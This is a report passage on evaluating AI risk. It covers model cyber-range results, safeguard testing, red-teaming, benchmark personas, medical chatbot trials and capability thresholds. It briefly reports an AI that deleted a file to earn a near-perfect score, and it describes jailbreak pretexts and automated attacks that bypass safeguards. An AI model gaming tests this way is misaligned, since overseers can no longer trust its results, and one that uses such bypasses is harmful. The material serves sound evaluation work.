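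Zhang reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on biological tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

The models' closeness to human experts suggests they had a high level of this particular ability. The small gap with o3 means publishing the weights would make similar ability available without the safeguards on OpenAI's hosted service. A gap of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance unless the test had thousands of questions. The comparison with DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models is the most relevant to marginal risk, because people could already download them. OpenAI concluded that the release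 might add some biological capability, but judged the increase marginal and went ahead.

That conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. A developer in this position should therefore report comparisons with both existing open models and a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before any of these models existed.

OpenAI's tests were also limited to the training methods and tools available in 2025, but people can keep improving a downloaded model for years. An evaluator can allow for this by testing with more computing power and better tools than today's threat actors have, or by adding a margin of safety to the estimate. Neither removes the uncertainty, and the developer can't take the model back if the estimate is too low.

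Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that offering a model only through hosted access may not keep its abilities scarce for long. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found in internal tests that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones. Later tests showed narrower gaps. The Institute cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

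### A hardened network with nobody watching

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published a result that shows how much a few test conditions can matter. It had built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to find out whether models could discover and use a way into a carefully designed company network by themselves. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

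Three OpenAI models attempted the range. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | Not applicable |
| Median cost to succeed | $168 | $429 | Not applicable |

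The five hours in the headline is the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against comparing it with the five months the Institute spent designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, which does not show how long human attackers would take to get through it. GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short.

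The Institute stated its test conditions unusually clearly. The table draws on Thesis9's account of those conditions, and its last column gives their likely effect on how the result applies elsewhere.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | The result overstates what people can get from the public product |
| Automated security controls, but no team watching and responding | Success is probably easier than on a well-monitored network |
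| More initial access to internal systems than the Institute intended, because of a setup error | The result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside |
| No internet access | The models may have done worse than they could have |
| A smaller network than most companies have, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to find a way through |
| No deliberate weakness | The result is more relevant to real networks than results from earlier ranges |

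The result is strong evidence that both Astra models can reliably compromise this network under these conditions. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. That figure applies to Zero Energy alone, because repeated runs on one network measure only how consistently a model succeeds there. To estimate how many other networks the models could compromise, the Institute would need to test a varied set.

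Because of the setup error, the models effectively started as intruders with a foothold, though they had no login details. The result therefore fits the threat model of an attacker already inside the network better than that of an outsider who still has to get in. It also has some bearing on the insider at the power company, although Zero Energy simulates a research firm's office network, not the systems that control a power supply. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

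An expert design review and automated controls did not stop these models, so those measures alone are no longer good evidence that a real network can withstand an intruder who has got inside and has similar AI. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The range result supports this for organisations that rely on their outer defences to keep intruders out.

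The result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. A security team could make a large difference. Suppose the team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have about a 1% chance of finishing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance would be about 20%, and at its fastest time, about 57%. The faster model could therefore be far more dangerous on a watched network, even though both have the same success rate on the unwatched range. These figures assume that the models would work the same way with a team present, which they might not.

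Another outside test suggests that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at other skills. Irregular, an AI security company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded at 52% of its evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, the average success rate rose from 85% to 100%. Progress on a range without active defenders may therefore overstate progress against a defended network.

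Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That appears to conflict with the Institute's result, but the two organisations tested different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". The definition matters because a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The Institute says its result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Readers could judge that claim more easily if the threshold specified which defences a hardened target must have and whether people must be watching it.

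The Institute's result also has limited relevance to ordinary users. The Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access. Approved security users can get a more permissive version, under monitoring, through a programme called Daybreak. The result is more informative about that programme, and about the damage someone could do with stolen weights, than about the public product.

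GPT-5.6 Sol's failure needs to be interpreted with similar care. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, different prompts or a larger token budget. When the Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on earlier ranges, it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. It describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is the right way to read both the successes and the failures.

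### Testing the safeguards in five steps

A developer that relies on safeguards needs evidence that they work for the deployment it plans. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for gathering that evidence.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, and can often do this by adapting an existing rule. For example, a policy that forbids users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The Institute recommends adding the threat actors and any assumptions, which makes the requirement much easier to test. A developer might require that someone with no security training, using ordinary accounts and up to 100 hours of work, can't get enough help from the model to pass the lateral-movement test. The safeguards fail this requirement if red-teamers succeed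 within those limits. A state agency's success after a year of work would still be important to know about, but it would fall outside the requirement.

The next step is to list the safeguards. The Institute distinguishes between system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards, which keep threat actors out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. In the example, these could be refusals and filters, identity checks, and a team that investigates newly reported weaknesses. The process doesn't cover model theft, so a developer needs a separate security plan for that.

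The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are good enough. It can commission red-teaming of the whole system or of individual parts, run the safeguards on existing sets of requests, or use AI to search for weaknesses automatically. These methods complement each other, since fixed sets are easy to repeat but include only requests that somebody has already thought of, while red-teamers can adapt to what they find. The Institute advises having outsiders collect the evidence or assess what the developer has collected. NIST adds that red-teamers shouldn't have incentives that conflict with their goal, and that developers should consider protecting them from legal action.

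Safeguards that work at launch may not work six months later, so the fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. The Institute sees value in giving this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details. Outsiders can then check whether the developer kept to its original requirement or adopted an easier one after seeing the results.

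### Turning red-team results into an estimate of risk

These five steps establish whether the safeguards meet a requirement, but the requirement may be too weak. To connect it with actual harm, the AI Security Institute worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the example, a hypothetical developer first estimates how much effort malicious actors need to evade its safeguards. The developer then enters this estimate into an "uplift model", together with results from capability evaluations and threat modelling, to estimate how much real misuse the safeguards discourage.

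Here is a simplified version of the reasoning, with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success with existing tools and a 0.5% chance with full help from the model. Without safeguards, the model would add four successful attacks a year to the one expected anyway.

Now suppose red-teamers need about 40 hours to bypass the safeguards and get the same help. Threat modellers estimate that only 10% of the 1,000 people would persist that long and the rest would go back to their existing tools. The model would then add 100 × 0.4%, or 0.4 successful attacks a year, so the safeguards would prevent 3.6. This estimate depends heavily on the share of people who persist.

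| Situation | Share who persist | Attacks added per year | Attacks prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 4.0 | 0 |
| Getting help takes 40 hours | 10% | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| The same effort, but more determined actors | 30% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| A way around the safeguards becomes public | 80% | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The table also shows the method's main weakness, which is that red-teamers can measure how many hours they needed but not how many malicious people would spend that long. That number has to come from evidence about past attackers or from expert judgement, and any error in it directly affects the result. A developer should therefore publish a range and identify the assumption that affects it most.

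Combining the results of separate tests can introduce another error. In the Institute's example, evaluators test different parts of the safeguards separately, because testing them all together is often impractical, and then combine the results. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and a monitoring system also misses 10%, the two together would miss 1% if their failures were unrelated, but 10% if both missed the same requests. Even a small test of the whole system can help show which figure is more accurate.

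How quickly a developer responds matters almost as much as the initial strength of the safeguards. In the example, if a way around the safeguards became public and the developer fixed it after two weeks, the model would add about 0.5 attacks over the year, only slightly more than before. If the fix took six months, the model would add 1.8. The Institute's safety case therefore includes a continuous signal of risk during deployment, such as repeated testing or rewards for people who report weaknesses, so that the developer can improve the safeguards or restrict the deployment before the estimate passes an unacceptable level.

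Safeguards on a hosted model also prevent less misuse when people have a good alternative. If an equally capable model is available to download, many people who give up on the hosted model will use the downloadable one instead. The number of attacks prevented could then fall close to zero, even though the safeguards are as hard to evade as before.

### Changes that make an earlier result out of date

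An evaluation result applies only while the conditions behind it hold. Changes made by the developer affect different parts of the conclusion than changes from outside.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or further training | Both what the model can do and what it will refuse | The capability and safeguard tests |
| New tools, internet access or connected software | Any finding that the model couldn't complete a step | The capability test with the new connections, then the product test |
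| Cheaper computing or larger budgets per task | Failures that came from running out of attempts or tokens | The failed tasks, with the larger budget |
| Wider access, such as a lower price or fewer account checks | The assumed actors and how many there are | The threat model and the risk estimate |
| Looser safeguards, or a newly published way around them | The estimate of what users can obtain | The red-team exercise and the risk estimate |
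| Released or stolen weights | Every conclusion that relies on the developer's safeguards or monitoring | The capability test after fine-tuning, with no credit for those protections |
| A comparable model that anyone can download | The estimate of marginal risk | The comparison with existing tools |
| Weaker defences at the target, or easier steps elsewhere in the attack | The assumption that other obstacles would stop the actor | The threat model, then tests for any step that has become critical |

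A small update may not need a full evaluation. OpenAI uses regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, to check that Astra withstands the methods that got around safeguards in previous testing periods. This takes little work, but it finds only old weaknesses that have returned. A developer that makes many small changes should also compare the current product with the last version that had a full evaluation. If it compares each update only with the one before, it may never notice how much the product has changed since that evaluation.

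Some changes become visible only once a model is in use. People may connect it to software that its developer never tested, or use it mainly for a task that the evaluation left out. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office discussed how information about real use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The taskforce brings together companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI). For a hosted model, information about real use can show that the evaluation assumed the wrong users or tools while the developer can still change the deployment.

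Developers should agree on the triggers before release and name someone who can restrict the product during testing. Otherwise a new tool may reach millions of users before anyone decides whether the old test result still applies. NIST also asks developers to consider whether they would learn of a weakness before the public does and how quickly they could fix it. Once a model's weights are published, early warning and a quick fix cannot protect people from copies already downloaded.

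## Naming the users and the people who could be harmed

Access rules and account checks determine who can use a system, but not who will use it or who else its answers will affect. Some users of a hospital's patient chatbot will be parents asking for a child, nurses in a hurry, or patients too ill to explain themselves well, but the hospital might test it as if every user were an adult asking about their own medicine. An evaluator who names these groups can choose prompts, graders and a definition of failure to suit each one.

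### Five groups to consider

The table uses the hospital chatbot as its example.

| Group | Example | Prompts | Graders | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Adult patients asking about their own medicines | Ordinary questions, with the gaps and misspellings of real messages | Pharmacists, and patients who can say whether they understood | Advice that is wrong, unclear or needlessly withheld |
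| Foreseeable but unintended users | A parent asking about a child's dose; a nurse checking one at work | Questions that reveal only gradually who is asking, or for whom | Children's pharmacists; nurses | An answer meant for an adult patient, or a refusal that points to no other help |
| Users at higher risk | A patient with kidney disease; someone thinking about suicide | The usual questions, with the risk stated, hinted at or left out | Specialists who know the person's circumstances | Advice that suits most patients but endangers this one |
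| Malicious users | Someone who wants to poison a relative or read another patient's records | Direct requests, false pretexts and repeated attempts | Toxicologists and security testers | Useful help towards the harm |
| People who never use the system | The child, the relative and the other patient | Requests in which the user's wishes conflict with someone else's safety | People who can judge the effect on the person outside the conversation | Harm to that person, even if the user is satisfied |

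For malicious users, the evaluator also needs a threat actor's profile that covers skill, money and time. People outside the conversation are the easiest to forget, because they never see the answer and can't complain about it. User ratings don't measure harm to them either, since someone who asks for a convincing false accusation against a neighbour may rate the result highly.

One person can belong to several groups, and people in different groups can send the same message. A question about how much of a painkiller is dangerous might come from a worried parent, a nurse, someone in despair or a poisoner. The evaluator has to define a reply acceptable for all of them, or test whether the chatbot finds out more before it answers.

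### The personas in AILuminate

The users defined in AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks from the non-profit association MLCommons, changed a lot between versions. The 2024 pilot covered one use, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes its three personas, or stock users: a typical adult, an adult with malicious intent and an adult at risk of harm. The malicious and at-risk personas knew very little about AI or how to get around its safeguards, and the at-risk persona covered only suicide and self-harm. The pilot left bystanders, victims' relatives and more sophisticated users for later. The paper also warns that few people are only vulnerable or only malicious, and that a prompt does not always reveal what its writer intends.

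*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that problems in the pilot could have given people a false sense of safety. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, 1.0, which has two personas. Naive users ask for hazardous material outright, while knowledgeable users try simple pretexts, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. Both are "malicious or vulnerable", so the benchmark no longer includes a typical adult. The personas now differ in how people ask rather than why. Someone planning a murder and someone considering suicide can therefore share a persona, although only the second needs a kind reply and a crisis line.

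The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property violations, defamation, hate and breaches of privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which matter only in some products, are sexual content and specialised advice on health, money, law or elections.

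Nine of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories mainly involve harm to someone other than the user. Suicide and specialised advice mainly endanger the user, and who is harmed by sexual content depends on the audience. AILuminate's hazard categories therefore cover harm to many people who never use the system, although its personas do not. For example, a reply fails the defamation category if it is verifiably false and likely to damage a living person's reputation, whatever the user wanted.

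AILuminate uses a group of AI models to grade replies, and its creators trained some of them on the majority verdicts of three human raters. For specialised advice, a reply passes if it includes a disclaimer, "regardless of whether the response appears to be true". A chatbot would therefore pass if it recommended double the right dose and suggested asking a pharmacist, but fail if it gave the right dose with no disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark doesn't cover. The hospital therefore can't rely on an AILuminate grade to assess the harm it cares about most.

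Most grades compare the percentage of a system's replies that break the rules with the same percentage for a reference system. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference score. If the reference broke the rules on 2% of the 12,000 prompts, a system that did so on about 120 to 360 of them would be graded "Good". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which is 0.1% of replies, or 12 in total. Each hazard also gets its own grade. The personas don't, but Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding grades for them in future.

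AILuminate's stated limits are that its prompts are artificial, each conversation ends after one reply, and the standard follows US cultural norms. It also leaves out bias and expert attackers, who adapt their prompts to the system's replies. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but that safety fell in every model tested with adversarial prompts. MLCommons now has a separate draft benchmark, Jailbreak v0.5, which measures how far safety falls under such attacks.

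The website still calls the main safety benchmark version 1.0, while MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* refers to version 1.1, which covers English and French. A report that cites a grade should give both the version and the language. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, by May 2026 the benchmark family had grown to 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models, and tests for AI agents were still in development.

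### Good models, poor results for patients

AILuminate sends prompts straight to a system, so it can't measure what people do with the replies. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

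Three doctors wrote and revised ten scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

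| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People in the control group | 1.76 times the odds of people using models | No significant difference from people using models |

The models alone were excellent at naming conditions but chose the wrong course of action more than 40% of the time. People who used the models did worse than the models alone on both questions, and worse than the control group at naming conditions.

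In the conversation records, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so some of the help was lost before the model made a useful suggestion. Participants then left many correct suggestions out of their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and users were hardly better at picking out the right ones.

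Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

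Tests without real users did not predict these problems. The researchers took 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with the results of people using the same models. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, were little better at predicting human results. Their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to real people's success. Their results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

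This is strong evidence against approving a medical chatbot on exam scores alone. It is weaker evidence about today's chatbots, because all three models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were healthy enough to complete a survey and had no real symptoms to describe or worry about. The team planned the human trial in advance but added the benchmark and simulation comparisons later. The journal issued a *Publisher Correction* (2026) in April, so the corrected version is the one to quote.

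### The same advice for different people

The Oxford sample resembled the UK population, so its main results describe people on average. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked how the safety of advice depends on who receives it. They used themes and wording from Reddit posts to prepare 48 questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, and had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them.

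People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, including details such as income, debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer for a generic user and again for the person in a profile. Scores ran from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe) and were based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

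The judge scored the answers at about 5, or "safe", for a generic user, but scored the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people. Scores for people with low vulnerability were between 5 and 6, so the generic score slightly understated how safe the advice was for them.

Real users might mention their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues tested the effect of adding one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts either by what 10 professionals per theme considered relevant or by what 100 regular chatbot users per theme said they would disclose. The choice made no significant difference because the two lists were so similar. For the health themes, they shared an average of 4.5 of the top five facts. With the added facts, scores for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the scores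 for a generic user.

The users' lists may overstate what people would tell a chatbot. People asked to rank 14 facts know that those facts might matter, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to mention and often left out something important. So when a prompt omits an important fact, the test should fail a chatbot that gives firm advice without asking for the missing information.

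The study's main weakness is that nobody checked the AI judge's scores against those of human experts, so the true drop may be larger or smaller than two points. Kempermann and colleagues take some reassurance from finding the same pattern across three models and two subjects, but the same judge scored them all and could have made the same mistake each time. It may have given lower scores whenever a profile mentioned poverty or illness. Giving the judge profiles whose problems are unrelated to the question, such as credit card debt for a question about a sprained ankle, could test this. If the scores fell just as much, the judge would be reacting to the profile rather than the advice.

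### Testing with people in a stated setting

NIST has tried to combine fixed prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary use in one programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each application handled one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a user's diet, or planning a trip.

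The tasks use plot spoilers as harmless proxies for private or dangerous information, unsuitable meals for the risks of personalised AI, and invented travel details for confident falsehoods. Each task went through three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators sent a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal they might cook, then filled in a questionnaire.

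In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report that any adult living in the United States could enrol in a public online red-teaming exercise held with the pilot, and 457 people did. They argue that developers' teams are often too uniform to find the harms that users would recognise.

Reviewers and testers both assessed the conversations, and NIST combined their answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 (highest risk). It published three examples. Each column below covers a different application and task, so scores can be compared only within a column.

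| Source of the score | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing, reviewers only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

Fixed prompts made the trip planner and television guide look safer than people found them, and made the meal planner look much riskier. But the meal planner's 6.30 comes from only eight prompts, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Such a short list can easily miss what ordinary users ask, or give too much weight to a rare request.

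The risk ratings also depended on who gave them. Field testers saw less risk in the meal planner than the reviewers did, and more in the television guide. One possible explanation is that people can usually tell when somebody has spoiled a plot but may not notice an unsuitable ingredient, though the pilot wasn't designed to test this. If it is right, it would be a good reason to have a dietitian check the meals as well as asking users whether they liked them.

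Across all levels of testing, NIST's reviewers looked at 508 conversations. In their calibrated judgements, they found a broken rule in 49 of 267 cases, or 18%. That figure includes both attacks and ordinary use, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a failure. The pilot is better evidence that the method is workable than that any particular application is safe. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run similar evaluations.

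### Professionals whom the system wrongly refuses

Under ARIA, an application fails if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. AILuminate counts only the release of prohibited content as a failure. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could do well on AILuminate while producing nothing useful, but considers such systems outliers.

The difference matters most for people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. A security engineer may need to reproduce an attack to fix a flaw, and a poisons specialist needs to know which doses kill. AILuminate's knowledgeable persona claims to be an AI safety researcher as a pretext, so a refusal counts as correct, even though a real researcher could send the same message. Under the grading rules, systems also must not enable dangerous activities by going beyond common knowledge, even when the user shows no sign of bad intent. This rule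 is defensible for an anonymous public chatbot but would be a poor one for a hospital pharmacy.

When legitimate users greatly outnumber malicious ones, even an accurate filter can refuse more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a system receives 10,000 sensitive requests, 9,900 from professionals and 100 from people who intend harm. If it refuses 5% of the professionals' requests and 90% of the malicious ones, it refuses 495 legitimate requests and 90 malicious ones, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes. That may be acceptable if one successful attack could kill thousands of people, but the decision maker should know about the mistaken refusals.

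To measure wrongful refusals, evaluators can collect requests from professionals and ask others in the same profession whether each request is normal. They can then send each request from an anonymous account, an account that claims a profession without proof, and an account that the developer has verified. A vague answer that leaves out the essential step should count as a refusal. Verification programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak can reduce wrongful refusals among the people they admit, so the test should also include legitimate users who may struggle to qualify, such as an independent security researcher or a nurse at a small clinic.

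### Language and age

A translated test keeps the assumptions behind the original. For AILuminate's first versions in other languages, Ghosh and colleagues let suppliers combine machine translation with human revision. They also commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the main suppliers had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking India, so Tattle worked with social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers. For a newer set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, MLCommons says the creators write for local cultures and native speakers check the prompts.

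Graders need the same local knowledge. An insult that depends on caste or a regional slang word may look harmless to a reviewer who reads only a translation, and an AI grader trained mostly on English may miss it too. Ghosh and colleagues name poor coverage by AI graders as a known obstacle to testing in many African languages. Kennedy and colleagues describe a more direct approach. In late 2024, Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that also ran the public exercise for ARIA, brought together people from nine countries to look for cultural and linguistic bias in AI models.

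A shared language can also hide differences between countries. In the Oxford trial, one conversation with a British participant included a partial US phone number and advice to call "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. A test in English should therefore state which country's laws, services and phone numbers count as correct.

Children are largely missing from this evidence. AILuminate's pilot assumed adult users, and both the Oxford trial and the public exercise for ARIA admitted only adults. A developer whose product will attract teenagers can't assume that the results apply to those users. Whether some outputs count as failures also depends on the user's age. AILuminate treats sexual content as a contextual hazard because it may be acceptable in one product but not in another aimed at children.

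Evaluators shouldn't ask children to provoke harmful replies. Teachers and child psychologists can write the risky prompts and grade the answers, while children, with their parents' consent, try only harmless tasks. For older people, age is often a poor substitute for the trait that matters. An evaluator can design a specific test for a user who "takes five medicines" or "can't read small print", but may resort to guessing whether a user "aged 75" is easily confused or struggles with computers.

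### How many groups to test

The hospital chatbot can perform well on average but often fail one group of users, as the early face recognition systems did. Suppose 10,000 patients use it, and it gives dangerous advice to 1% of the 9,500 at ordinary risk (95 people) and 20% of the 500 with kidney disease (100 people). The overall rate is just under 2%, but the patients with kidney disease, who make up 5% of the total, receive more than half of the dangerous advice.

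Finding this takes deliberate recruitment. To estimate a failure rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs roughly 246 people. A random sample of 246 patients would include only about 12 with kidney disease. The number of participants needed multiplies with every trait. Three languages, three age bands, two levels of expertise and three levels of vulnerability make 54 combinations, and testing 246 people in each would take 13,284 participants, about ten times as many as the Oxford trial.

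Personas are much cheaper, but they can easily become stereotypes. The study by Kempermann and colleagues defined high vulnerability as several compounding problems, so an imaginary client might be poor, ill and isolated at once. Many real people have one of these problems and manage the others well. The study also used only three profiles for each level and theme, so one writer's idea of a vulnerable person could strongly affect the result. Similarly, the simulated patients in the Oxford trial behaved far more alike than real people do.

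The problem remains when an evaluation leaves out personas, just as it does when one leaves out the threat actor. Kempermann and colleagues point out that graders who know nothing about the user assume an average person. That person usually has no kidney disease, reads English well and can afford to see a doctor.

The best compromise is to choose a few groups based on how the harm would reach them. A trait is worth testing separately if it changes which answer is correct, whether the person can understand and act on the answer, or how badly a mistake would hurt them. For the hospital, kidney disease qualifies because it can change the safe dose. Income might not matter for a dosing question, but it would for advice to buy an expensive treatment.

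The hospital could start with cheap scripted prompts that vary one trait at a time, and ask patients with that trait whether the prompts sound like them. If changing the trait makes the answers less safe, or if the answers depend on what patients choose to mention, the hospital should test with real people. It should report each group's result with its sample size, and name the groups it considered but did not test. If nobody has tested the chatbot with patients who speak little English, for example, the hospital can keep an interpreter and a phone line available for them until somebody does.

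## Setting thresholds and performance expectations before the test

A hospital that has chosen which patients to test its chatbot with still has to decide what rate of dangerous answers it can tolerate. If it waits for the results, anyone who wants to launch the chatbot can argue that the observed rate is acceptable. A developer testing for weapons risks has the same problem. Before running the test, both need to derive a numerical threshold from their scenario and write down how they will interpret each possible result.

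### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as moving through a monitored network and wiping a server in 10% of attempts. A risk threshold limits harm, for example to one extra successful attack every ten years. A test can measure capability fairly directly, but risk also depends on how many people will try, how defenders respond and how much damage a successful attack does.

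Gekker and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds. They want experts to be able to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Risk thresholds usually fail this requirement because experts who agree on a test result may still disagree about the number of attackers.

Real capability thresholds can be strongly linked to serious harm but still too vague to apply consistently. One of OpenAI's two conditions for its Critical cyber threshold is that a model can, unaided, find and exploit previously unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Experts could easily disagree about how many systems count as "many". An evaluator could settle this in advance by naming 20 fully updated products and requiring working exploits for at least five.

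A risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. In the power-company example, suppose two insiders a year would each attempt one attack, and both would fail without the model. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, it adds an average of one successful attack every five years. A decision maker who will accept only one every ten years needs a threshold of 5%. Gekker and colleagues also allow evaluators to set the capability threshold by comparison with what threat actors can already do.

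The chosen level determines how many trials the test needs. To rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 29 independent failures in a row. With only ten trials, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing them all and going unnoticed. Easier tasks are also worth including because they show how quickly models are approaching the threshold.

The evaluator should also decide in advance what counts as a success. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system that had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing and received an almost perfect score.

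### Rule-out and rule-in scores

An evaluator can set a rule-out score, which they will treat as strong evidence that a capability of concern is absent, and a rule-in score, which they will treat as strong evidence that it is present. Many tests can support only one of these scores.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives an invented example in which a developer wants to know whether a model has expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Novices (science or engineering undergraduates) score 60% on a multiple-choice test. The developer registers in advance that a model score below 60% will be strong evidence against the capability, because answering these questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more will be only minor evidence for the capability and will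 require further testing. The test can therefore be used to rule the capability out, but ruling it in would require a harder test.

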